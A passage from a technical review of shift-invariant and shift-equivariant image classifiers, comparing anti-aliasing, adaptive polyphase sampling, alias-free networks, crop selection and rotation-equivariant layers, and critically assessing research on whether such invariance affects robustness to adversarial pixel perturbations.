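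For the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 from the earlier section on layers, ordinary max pooling gives 0 1 0 1 before a one-pixel shift and 1 1 1 1 after it. Adding a blur that weights three neighbouring values by 1, 2 and 1 and divides by 4 changes these outputs to 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. They are closer together, and both now add up to 3. But if the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies a ReLU, the first output keeps two positive values and the second becomes all zeros, so the method has no guarantee for any shift smaller than the total stride.

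Blurring does help on average. The paper tested nine ImageNet networks and measured consistency, which is how often two randomly shifted crops of an image received the same label. With the five-value blur 1 4 6 4 1, consistency rose in all nine networks, by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. For ResNet-50 it rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, so the blur removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which is surprising because the blur discards fine detail. The blurred ResNet-50 was also more stable under small rotations and changes of size, and made fewer errors on noisy images.

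Blurring and augmentation provide some of the same benefit. On CIFAR-10, the strongest blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% when training included no shifted images, but only from 96.6% to 98.8% when it did. Letting training adjust the five blur weights lowered consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%, since the loss does not reward consistency.

Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred ImageNet networks with their own one-pixel shifts. The label still changed in about 15% of trials with small pictures on a black canvas, and in up to 20% of trials with the least typical of the ordinary crops. They attribute these changes to the nonlinear steps. Another likely contributor is that the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet versions have no blur at their first strided convolution, where running at full resolution would have taken too much computation.

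The extra time is small, at most 12.3% per image for the VGG network on CIFAR-10. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the method by predicting a different blur for each location from the image content.

### Choosing the sampling grid by content

A layer with stride 2 can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered positions of a row, and ordinary layers always keep the same ones. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, let the content decide. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes both candidates and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. Four numbers are enough to see why this works:

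| Row | Values 1 and 3 | Values 2 and 4 | Ordinary stride keeps | Adaptive sampling keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 2 0 1 | 5 0 | 2 1 | 5 0 | 5 0 |
| Shifted by one: 1 5 2 0 | 1 2 | 5 0 | 1 2 | 5 0 |
| Shifted by two: 0 1 5 2 | 0 5 | 1 2 | 0 5 | 0 5 |

A cyclic shift only swaps the two candidates or reorders the values within them. Their sums of squares stay at 25 and 5, so the method always keeps the candidate containing 5 and 0. Ordinary subsampling gives totals of 5, 3 and 5, whereas adaptive sampling gives 5 every time. A ReLU can't undo this consistency as it can with blurring, because the retained values are identical, not just similar. An image has four candidate grids at stride 2, and the layer must use the same grid for all its channels.

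With global pooling at the end, the network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, even before training. On ImageNet, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. But neither network had trained on shifted images. When Chaman and Dokmanić added random shifts to training on CIFAR-10, the accuracy advantage shrank to 0.3 points for ResNet-18 and became a 0.4-point loss for ResNet-50, so the lasting benefit is consistency.

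The features inside the network are not strictly equivariant. In the table, the first one-pixel shift leaves the output where it was, and the next moves it by one position. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that the movement depends on the content as well as the shift, which the definition of equivariance does not allow. This does not affect a classifier with global pooling, but it would affect a network that labels every pixel. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) presents a matching upsampling layer for such networks, along with a rule for choosing the grid that is trained rather than fixed in advance.

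The guarantee has two minor exceptions. If two candidates tie, the choice can depend on position, which happened for at most 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The guarantee can also fail for feature maps with an odd width, because their odd and even positions no longer alternate at the wraparound. With 30-pixel images, which shrink to 15 pixels after one downsampling layer, a ResNet-18's consistency was 98.1%.

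Real camera movements expose two larger gaps. When Chaman and Dokmanić used ordinary zero padding and let black pixels enter at the edge, the exact method's consistency on CIFAR-10 fell to 95.1% for ResNet-18, the same as the approximate five-value blur. Combining the two methods gave 96.3%, and the unmodified network scored 90.8%.

The other gap is fractional shifts, which create new values. Shifting 5 2 0 1 by half a pixel by averaging neighbours gives 3 3.5 1 0.5. The method now keeps 3.5 and 0.5, which add up to 4 instead of 5.

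Computing the sums of squares lengthened a run of ResNet-18 from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds per image, or by 46%.

### Alias-free convolutional networks

Michaeli and colleagues aim to cover fractional shifts as well by removing every source of aliasing from ConvNeXt. They subsample only after an ideal blur, which removes every wave too short for the new grid. The remaining source is the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each value. A ReLU has a sharp corner, so it can create arbitrarily short waves, and no finite grid can represent all of them.

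They replace the activation function with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns for each channel. Squaring a wave with 10 cycles across the image gives a constant plus a wave with 20 cycles. A polynomial of degree 2 therefore at most doubles the number of cycles, and a finer grid can represent the result.

Suppose the original grid can represent waves of up to 10 cycles. The layer first interpolates the feature map onto a grid 1.5 times as fine, which can represent up to 15 cycles, and then applies the polynomial. Waves with 15 to 20 cycles are too short for this grid and appear as false waves with 15 down to 10 cycles. The layer then deletes everything above 10 cycles, including all the false waves, and returns to the original grid. The remaining waves are the same as if the polynomial had acted on a continuous image. In general, a polynomial of degree d needs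 a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine.

Layer normalisation also needs to change. It divides each position by its own standard deviation, which is a nonlinear step, so Michaeli and colleagues instead divide the whole layer by a single number.

They trained the network after each change. Rows two to six of the table each keep the changes from the rows above. All the networks in the table use circular padding, and the consistency figures are for cyclic shifts.

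| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial activation | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal blur before subsampling | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra activation before the first blur | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| New normalisation | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid around each activation | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |
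| Adaptive polyphase sampling only | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% |

Adding the blur sharply reduced accuracy because ConvNeXt has no nonlinear step before its first subsampling, so the blur acted directly on the photograph and lowered its resolution. Adding an activation function before the blur recovered most of the lost accuracy. Consistency stayed near 97% until the last source of aliasing was removed, as expected from the stacking rule.

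The best repair depends on the type of shift. Over cyclic shifts of 1 to 31 whole pixels in each direction, worst-case accuracy was 76.6% for the unmodified network, 82.1% with adaptive sampling and 81.0% for the alias-free network. Over a set of fractional shifts of up to one pixel, the alias-free network again scored 81.0%, but adaptive sampling scored 76.3%, slightly worse than the unmodified network's 77.8%.

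The guarantee also holds on unfamiliar images. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, the other two networks lost a larger share of their accuracy to fractional shifts as the corruption got worse, up to 23%. The shifts did not lower the alias-free network's accuracy, although the corruptions did.

The proof does not cover crop shifts, and the alias-free network has a smaller advantage on them. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, its worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the unmodified network's and 2 points higher than adaptive sampling's.

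The proof also assumes that the image being sampled has no detail too fine for the pixel grid. Michaeli and colleagues argue that camera lenses remove such detail, but they concede that nonlinear processing inside the camera can break equivariance before the image reaches the network.

Training took 418 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 84 for the unmodified network and 93 with adaptive sampling. Running the trained network took 9.2 milliseconds per image instead of 1.4. Michaeli and colleagues expect better-optimised code to reduce the gap considerably.

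### Attention that preserves shifts

Ordinary attention in a vision transformer also breaks equivariance to fractional shifts, because it turns comparisons between tokens into weights with the softmax function, which is nonlinear. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) avoids this with a form of attention that does not compare positions with each other.

Each token produces three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. Stack them into tables Q, K and V, with one row per position and one column per channel. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and computes

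Q(KᵀV).

Each entry of KᵀV multiplies one channel of the keys by one channel of the values, position by position, and adds up the products:

(KᵀV)ᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kᵢ[n] Vⱼ[n].

After a whole-token cyclic shift, the same products appear in a different order, so the sum is unchanged. For fractional shifts, one can write each channel as a sum of waves. A complex number describes each wave, with its size giving the wave's strength and its phase giving the wave's position. Shifting the image by τ multiplies the number for frequency ω by the phase factor e^(iωτ), in the keys and the values alike. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of products over positions equals, up to a constant, the sum over frequencies of the key's number times the complex conjugate of the value's number. Taking the conjugate reverses the phase, so the two factors cancel:

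e^(iωτ) × e^(−iωτ) = 1.

For example, suppose one key channel and one value channel are both 1 0 −1 0, a wave with one cycle. Their products are 1 0 1 0, which add up to 2. Shifting both channels by half a pixel gives 0.71 0.71 −0.71 −0.71. Each product is now 0.5, and the sum is still 2.

When the image shifts, KᵀV stays fixed while Q moves with the image. Multiplying Q by this fixed matrix only mixes its channels, so the output moves with the image too. Cross-covariance attention, which compares channels with channels, is shift-equivariant for the same reason. Its softmax acts on sums of products that the shift doesn't change, so it preserves the equivariance.

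The model is a modified XCiT, a transformer that already uses cross-covariance attention and forms its patches with a series of strided convolutions. Michaeli and Soudry added an ideal blur before the subsampling in each convolution and removed the position codes. They added a class token only in the last two blocks, where it contributes a constant to KᵀV and is itself invariant. A class token is therefore compatible with shift invariance if the attention layers are suitable.

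One source of aliasing remains. Polynomial activation functions cut the accuracy of the smallest version from 70.4% to 65.8%, so the final model keeps GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and applies it on a finer grid. This reduces aliasing without eliminating it, and the complete model is only nearly invariant. These are the ImageNet results for XCiT-Small under cyclic shifts:

| | Unmodified | Adaptive polyphase sampling | Alias-free |
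|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst case, whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Worst case, half-pixel steps of up to 3 pixels | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The worst-case test in half-pixel steps is mild for adaptive sampling. Any two half-pixel shifts differ by a whole number of pixels, and the method handles whole-pixel shifts exactly, so the grid produces only four distinct cases per image. Other fractions would probably lower its score further. The training times are also not perfectly comparable, because the unmodified model trained on batches of 1,024 images and the others on batches of 512.

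In a separate test of crop shifts, Michaeli and Soudry moved the crop window by up to 6 pixels and compared the three models with three other transformers. The alias-free model had the best worst-case accuracy, and it also led under small fractional shifts with simple interpolation. This ranking comes from one dataset and does not extend the guarantee.

The evidence is weak for Michaeli and Soudry's suggestion that built-in invariance can help large transformers adapt to small datasets. The alias-free XCiT-Small was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the unmodified one on three datasets when both started from ImageNet-trained weights, but 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate when both were trained from scratch on the same datasets.

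### Selecting the crop

Shifman and Weiss change the network's input rather than the network. Their method scores every possible crop of the image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If a shifted version of the image has the same highest-scoring crop, the classifier receives identical pixels, so it computes identical features and output.

The score can be any fixed function of the pixels inside the crop, even one that doesn't find the object, because a crop then keeps its score when it appears elsewhere in the frame. One of their scores multiplies the crop by a fixed table of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to large blobs that differ from their surroundings.

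The theorem concerns images of n by n pixels, crops of k by k pixels and crop shifts of up to Δ whole pixels. If the highest score is equally likely to occur at any crop position, the probability that some permitted shift changes the output is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The proof relies on counting crop positions. A 224-pixel image has 85 possible positions for a 140-pixel crop along each axis. Shifting the image by up to one pixel either way brings the total to 87, of which 83 are available in every version of the image. If the best crop overall is among those 83 along both axes, every version yields the same crop. The chance of that is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, it falls to 42%.

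This is the only theorem here about the shifts that a turning camera produces, but it concerns probability and doesn't identify which images are safe. It also depends on the assumption about the scores, which there is no particular reason to expect the blob filter to satisfy.

Measured results are better than the bound because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. The ranges in the table cover the two scores, and the worst case is over all crop shifts up to the stated size.

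| | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with crop selection | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-L with crop selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.4–82.7% | 83.5% | 78.1–78.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, worst case, 1 pixel | 62.4% | 94.7–95.1% | 65.6% | 94.5–95.0% |
| Label, worst case, 1 pixel | 93.5% | 98.7–98.8% | 94.4% | 98.3–98.5% |
| Label, worst case, 9 pixels | 84.2% | 89.5–89.9% | 85.7% | 86.2–87.4% |

The abstract reports a 1% loss of accuracy, but DINOv2 lost 1.5 to 1.7 points and ConvNeXt-L lost 4.5 to 5.4. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 images, so small differences are uncertain, but a 5-point loss is unlikely to be chance. For an application that uses only ConvNeXt-L's labels and has to tolerate shifts of 9 pixels, gaining at most 1.7 points of stability doesn't justify losing that much accuracy. The case for the repair is much stronger for image search with DINOv2 features.

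The loss arises because a 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the image. Larger crops preserve more content but leave fewer positions to choose from. Shifman and Weiss expect that selecting 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image would not reduce accuracy compared with standard classifiers, but the bound for one-pixel shifts is then only 78%.

If the method also considers crops that wrap around the edges, every cyclic shift of an image contains the same set of crops, so the output is exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts for any crop size. In this form, DINOv2 reached 83.9% on the full ImageNet validation set, close to its usual 84.1%. Neither form handles fractional shifts, though Shifman and Weiss think enlarging the image before choosing the crop could help.

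Crop selection requires no retraining and only one multiplication with a filter per crop, so it is the easiest of these repairs to add to a large model that someone else has trained.

### Extending the construction to rotation

An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same kernel at every position. In 2016, Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended this to other transformations with group-equivariant convolutions, which also apply the kernel in every orientation. For quarter turns, the first layer computes four feature maps from each kernel ψ:

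F(p, r) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(r⁻¹(q − p)),

where p is a position, r is one of the four rotations, and q runs over the pixels. If ψ detects edges with the bright side on the right, its rotated copies detect edges with the bright side at the top, on the left and at the bottom. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each of the four maps and moves it to the next orientation. This is a fixed rule, so the layer is equivariant.

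Later layers have to preserve equivariance to quarter turns. Their kernels take all four orientations as input, and each rotated copy of a kernel has its weights turned in space and reordered across the orientations. Pooling over all positions and orientations at the end makes the output invariant to quarter turns.

Rotation equivariance is guaranteed to be exact only for rotations that map the pixel grid onto itself. Designers can add more orientations, but a 10-degree rotation requires interpolation, which makes the equivariance approximate. Stride can break equivariance even for rotations that preserve the grid. In a row of six pixels, a stride of 2 keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, and turning the image upside down moves these to 6, 4 and 2, which the layer discards. With seven pixels, it keeps 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the rotation maps onto the same set of positions. Rotation equivariance also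 doesn't fix aliasing under small shifts, so a network may need a separate repair for that. Whether rotation equivariance helps against adversarial perturbations is a separate question.

With the same number of learned kernels, such a layer produces four times as many feature maps. If the designer instead keeps the number of maps fixed, the computation stays about the same and the later layers have a quarter as many weights.

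### Comparing the repairs

The choice depends on the movement the application must tolerate. For an object on a plain background, a cyclic shift is a fair model of real motion, so the alias-free network may be worth its drawbacks. If a trained model is already in use and the camera turns slightly, crop selection is the natural thing to try first. Blurring suits someone who is going to train a network anyway and wants an easy improvement but doesn't need a guarantee.

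| Repair | Guarantee | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stride | Exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Fractional and crop shifts | Up to 256 times the computation in the last block of a small VGG |
| Blurring | None for shifts below the total stride | All small shifts, though consistency improves | Up to 12% more running time; accuracy usually rises |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | Exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, except for ties and odd-sized maps | Fractional and crop shifts | 46% more running time for ResNet-18 |
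| Alias-free CNN | Exact for all cyclic shifts, including fractional ones | Crop shifts | 5 times the training time, 6.6 times the running time, 1.1 points of accuracy |
| Alias-Free ViT | Exact for the attention layers; about 99% measured consistency for the model | Crop shifts; slight aliasing from GELU | 7 times the training time, 0.2 points of accuracy |
| Crop selection | At least 91% of outputs unchanged under one-pixel crop shifts, if scores behave randomly | Fractional shifts; larger crop shifts | No retraining; 1.5 to 5.4 points of accuracy |
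| Group-equivariant convolutions | Exact for quarter turns, if the strides respect them | Other angles; aliasing under shifts | Four times the feature maps per kernel |

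## Whether invariance protects against adversarial perturbations

A shift-invariant network is not necessarily robust to small adversarial changes to the pixels. In several experiments, the more invariant networks were easier to attack. In a few others they were harder to attack, but the networks compared differed in more than their invariance.

### The directions that invariance leaves free

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 values, so its space has 3,072 dimensions. Shifted copies of the image are other points in this space, and a shift-invariant classifier gives them all the same label. Whole-pixel cyclic shifts produce 1,024 separate points. Including fractional shifts, rotations and rescalings turns this set into a four-dimensional surface. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly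 can move the image in all 3,072 dimensions. The attack succeeds if the image reaches the decision boundary, where the label changes, and invariance does not determine how far away that boundary is.

Exact invariance even passes adversarial perturbations from an image to its copies. Suppose that adding δ to an image x changes its label. For a cyclic shift g,

f(gx + gδ) = f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ),

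so the shifted perturbation gδ changes the label of the shifted image, and it is the same size as δ. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, conclude that attacks on an exactly invariant classifier succeed equally often on original and transformed images.

Adaptive polyphase sampling, one of the repairs described earlier, can be invariant to cyclic shifts and still be sensitive to small changes in pixel values. From the row 3 1 0 3, it can keep either 3 0 or 1 3. It keeps 1 3, which has the larger sum of squares (10 versus 9) and adds up to 4. Raising the first pixel by 0.2 brings the other pair's sum of squares to 10.24, so the method now keeps 3.2 0, which adds up to 3.2. The total falls by 0.8, four times the change to the pixel, even though cyclically shifting either row leaves its total unchanged.

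The vocabulary can hide the difference. Michaeli and colleagues report robustness to "adversarial translations", but these are worst-case shifts and not arbitrary pixel changes.

### One white dot and one black dot

Invariance can also move the decision boundary closer to the images. Singla, Ge and colleagues prove this for a simple problem in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. One class contains a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other contains a single image of a black dot on a grey background. Grey pixels have the value 0, the white dot 1 and the black dot −1.

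A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and compares the score with a threshold. If the squared weights add up to 1, the margin is the gap between the two classes' scores. With the threshold in the middle, each image is half the margin from the boundary. Without shift invariance, the best classifier puts all its weight on the dot's pixel, which gives scores of 1 and −1 and a margin of 2. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to fade the dot to grey, and then a person could not name the class either.

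A shift-invariant classifier must give the right label wherever the dot is. As the section on classifier heads explained, a linear classifier can then use only average brightness. The same reasoning limits the margin. Let S(x) be the sum of an image's d pixel values and S(w) the sum of the weights. Over all cyclic shifts, the average score of x is S(w)S(x)/d. The lowest score of a white dot can't be above the white dots' average, and the highest score of a black dot can't be below theirs, so

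margin ≤ S(w) × [1 − (−1)] / d ≤ 2√d / d = 2/√d.

The second step holds because weights whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at most √d. Equal weights on all pixels achieve the limit. These are the values for a 28 by 28 image, which has 784 pixels:

| | Without shift invariance | With shift invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 0.07 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.036 |
| Change per pixel that reaches the boundary | 1, at the dot | 0.0013, everywhere |

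The last entry is 1/784. Subtracting 1/784 from every pixel brings the total brightness of the white-dot image to zero, and the image looks the same. In a larger image, the necessary change is even smaller.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one can be invariant without being this fragile. A classifier could add the highest and lowest pixel values and answer "white" if the result is positive. Global max pooling can compute this from two channels, one with the pixel values and one with their negatives. The smallest successful attack lowers the white dot to just under 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, a distance of about 0.71 however large the image is. No classifier that labels all the shifted dots correctly can guarantee robustness at a larger distance, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only 1.41 apart. In this example, invariance reduces the achievable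 distance from 1 to 0.71, and the rest of the loss comes from using a linear rule.

Singla and colleagues also prove that some neural networks learn the fragile rule. They use the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between images that predicts what an infinitely wide network learns. For a fully connected network with two layers and no bias terms, the similarity of images z and x is

k(z, x) = [2(z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ] / π,

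where φ is the angle between them. The two training images are opposites, x and −x, so the network's score for z is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). The angle between z and −x is π − φ, which has the same sine, so the sine terms cancel and the difference is 2(z·x). The network is linear, with the large margin.

In a convolutional network with global average pooling, the kernel averages k over all pairs of patches, one from each image. After the same cancellation, the score is proportional to S(z)S(x), so it depends on z only through its total brightness. This gives the margin of 2/√d.

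The proof assumes exactly two training images that are opposites of each other, but ordinary trained networks of finite width behaved similarly on the dots. Changing the label required a perturbation of size about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the shift-invariant CNN.

### Comparisons on real images

To test whether this happens with real data, Singla and colleagues attacked networks with different degrees of shift invariance. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly to increase the loss, then brings it back within the permitted distance of the original. In every comparison in the table, the less invariant networks were more robust to strong attacks. The percentages are consistency under shifts.

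| Images | Less invariant | More invariant |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected, 16–21% | One-layer CNN, invariant by construction |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | ResNets |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 35%; sparse fully connected network, 29% | ResNets, over 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78% | Other CNNs, over 85% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32, 78%; ViT-B/16, 84% | ResNet-50, 87%; ResNet-101, 88% |

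Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about invariance, because the networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet and a ResNet have different depths, kernel sizes and heads. Only the ResNet uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and which earlier research had suggested as a cause of adversarial vulnerability. Singla and colleagues tested that explanation with VGG networks that lack batch normalisation, and AlexNet was still more robust, but the other differences remain. In the transformer comparisons, the gap in consistency can be less than four points, while almost everything else about the architecture changes.

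Accuracy is another confounder. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the less invariant networks were less accurate on unchanged images, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. A network that responds only weakly to its input could produce the same pattern. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two kinds of network had similar accuracy on unchanged images, so those results are more convincing.

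The best-controlled test uses the MNIST networks from the section on classifier heads, which have the same kernels and training and differ only in their amount of circular padding. The networks with the most padding were the most invariant and were less robust than the others. This is good evidence that invariance can cause vulnerability, at least in a one-layer network on handwritten digits.

In another experiment in the paper, Singla and colleagues found that the effect can reverse. They made two artificial datasets of 2,000-value signals. In the first, every class consists of random patterns at right angles to each other. In the second, one class contains waves with an odd number of cycles and the other waves with an even number. The table gives the average distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack found, where n is the number of signals in each class.

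| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random patterns, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance made the network less robust on the random patterns and two to three times as robust on the waves. Shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns that the classifier must label correctly, and together they span all 2,000 dimensions. But a shifted wave is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine waves already in its class, so shift invariance gives the classifier nothing new to separate.

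The average-brightness argument can't explain the second result. These waves all have an average of zero, so a linear shift-invariant classifier could not separate the classes, and the CNN must have used a nonlinear rule.

Singla and colleagues suspect that the margin matters more than the number of dimensions. In a third dataset, they gave all the patterns in a class a common component, which widens the margin. Strengthening this component raised the fully connected network's distance from 0.106 to 0.181 with 50 patterns per class and from 0.060 to 0.170 with 200. With a wide margin, the number of patterns made little difference. They call their explanation tentative, and it rests on artificial data.

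### Training for rotation invariance

Kamath and colleagues varied the training instead of the architecture. They trained ordinary and group-equivariant versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images, widening the range of angles in steps up to ±180 degrees. As the range grew, more of the models' predictions stayed the same under rotation, but fewer did under PGD attacks. The same pattern held for translations, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

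The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from about 65% without rotations to 20% with the full range of rotations. The average distance to the decision boundary also fell, from about 5 to below 4.

Conversely, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made networks more robust to pixel changes but less invariant to rotations and translations. Larger perturbations in training increased both effects. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. Rotation angles are random, and PGD may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

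| Training | Unchanged images | Rotated images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| With rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial, then with rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| With rotations, then a gradual mixture | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

The first two rows are a direct test of whether invariance implies robustness. Training with rotations raised accuracy on rotated images by 50 points, but the network still had no protection against PGD.

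The evidence that rotation invariance does harm is less clear. Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points, but it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 25. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, about 56% were still classified correctly under attack when it was trained without rotations, and 60% when it was trained with them. The combined task may be too hard for this network. The results for ordinary training don't have quite the same problem, because Kamath and colleagues count changed labels instead of wrong ones. Even so, a network trained on a harder task probably has more images close to its decision boundary.

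The method in the last row increases the rotation range and the perturbation size together during training. It did better than adversarial training with rotations on all three measures, so part of the apparent conflict came from how the network was trained. Training for one property after the other does not work, as the fifth row shows.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial dataset. One strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, and many weak features each carry a little information. A rotation rearranges the weak features, while a small pixel attack can reverse them all. If s is the accuracy under random rotations, the accuracy under attack is at most

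1 − s(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.6 and s = 97%, for example, this limit is 35%. But the paper's supplement shows that the same bound applies to accuracy on unchanged images. The theorem therefore describes the drawback of relying on weak features, which any very accurate classifier must do on these data, whether invariant or not.

### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that equivariant layers make CNNs more robust even if the networks never see an attacked image in training. Their baseline is a CNN with 4 or 10 convolutional layers. The parallel designs replace its first layer with several branches and pass their combined outputs to the remaining layers. One branch is an ordinary convolution, one is equivariant to quarter turns, and in some versions a third processes the image at several sizes. These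 are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 under PGD, where ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value:

| First layer | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5% | Under 1% |
| Ordinary and scale branches | 21.3% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary and rotation branches | 24.7% | 3.8% |
| All three branches | 29.6% | 6.0% |

Arranging the layers in sequence instead of in parallel gave little robustness in the 10-layer networks. But a 10-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns did remarkably well. On CIFAR-10, it almost matched an ordinary CNN with adversarial training:

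| Accuracy under PGD | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, ordinary training | 65.0% | 58.9% | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary CNN, adversarial training | 67.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 42.1% |

Kamath and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether invariance protects against adversarial perturbations, though such protection would be important if it held up. Their VGG-16 with ordinary training scored 0.05% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), and their group-equivariant networks also lost robustness quickly under PGD.

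Wang and colleagues' theory does not explain it. Their first theorem concerns the gradient of the gap between two class scores, which measures how fast that gap changes with the pixels. For an equivariant network, the gradient has the same size at an image and all its rotated copies, but that size can be large. The linear classifier for the shifted dots satisfies the corresponding condition exactly, since its gradient is the same everywhere, yet its boundary is only 0.036 away.

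A second theorem compares perturbations that stay within the set of an image's transformed copies with perturbations that leave it. For quarter turns, this set contains only four separate images, so every small perturbation leaves it. In the proof, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equivariance "offers no constraint" on how the gradient varies outside the set. The theorems also do not apply to the parallel designs as a whole, because the ordinary branch and later layers in these designs are not equivariant to rotation.

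Wang and colleagues also argue that averaging gradients over several orientations or sizes makes them smoother. This is a more plausible mechanism, but they don't derive how much smoother the gradients become or how far the boundary moves.

The paper describes its robustness bounds as "certified" under CLEVER, but CLEVER only estimates a safe distance and doesn't guarantee it. It divides the gap between two class scores by the largest gradient near the image, so a gap of 2 and a largest gradient of 10 give a distance of 0.2. CLEVER estimates the largest gradient from samples, which can miss the true maximum. If an unsampled point nearby has a gradient of 40, the guaranteed distance is only 0.05.

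The accuracy figures therefore depend on the attacks, and Wang and colleagues used only PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. They do not report how many steps PGD took. The number could matter a great deal, since at ε = 0.10 the fully equivariant network scored 44.9% under FGSM and 12.5% under PGD. Such attacks can also fail because the gradient is misleading, even though an adversarial example exists nearby. A common stronger test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a version with 100 iterations and 5 restarts. A score of 52% without adversarial training needs at least this kind of test before anyone relies on it.

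The paper's results on corrupted images are a further reason for caution. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images that already had noise, blur or similar damage. At ε = 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the baseline CNN, 13.6% with a rotation branch and 3.0% with both rotation and scale branches. The last design, which was best on CIFAR-100, did worse than the baseline here. Each average comes from five training runs that varied little, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. There appears to be no published replication from 2026, with AutoAttack or otherwise.

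### Anti-aliasing as a shared cause

Research on aliasing provides better evidence that shift consistency and adversarial robustness can improve together. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, changed common layers to reduce aliasing and found that this alone made classifiers more robust. Combining these changes with adversarial training improved robustness to L2-bounded perturbations, with little or no loss of robustness to L∞-bounded ones. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites a finding that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing in their downsampling layers than other networks.

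Aliasing can help an attacker. Suppose the attacker adds the pattern ε, −ε, ε, −ε to a row of pixels. The changes cancel on average, but a layer with a stride of 2 may keep only the positive ones, so the next layer receives a uniform increase of ε. Blurring the row first with weights (1, 2, 1)/4 removes the pattern, because (−ε + 2ε − ε)/4 = 0.

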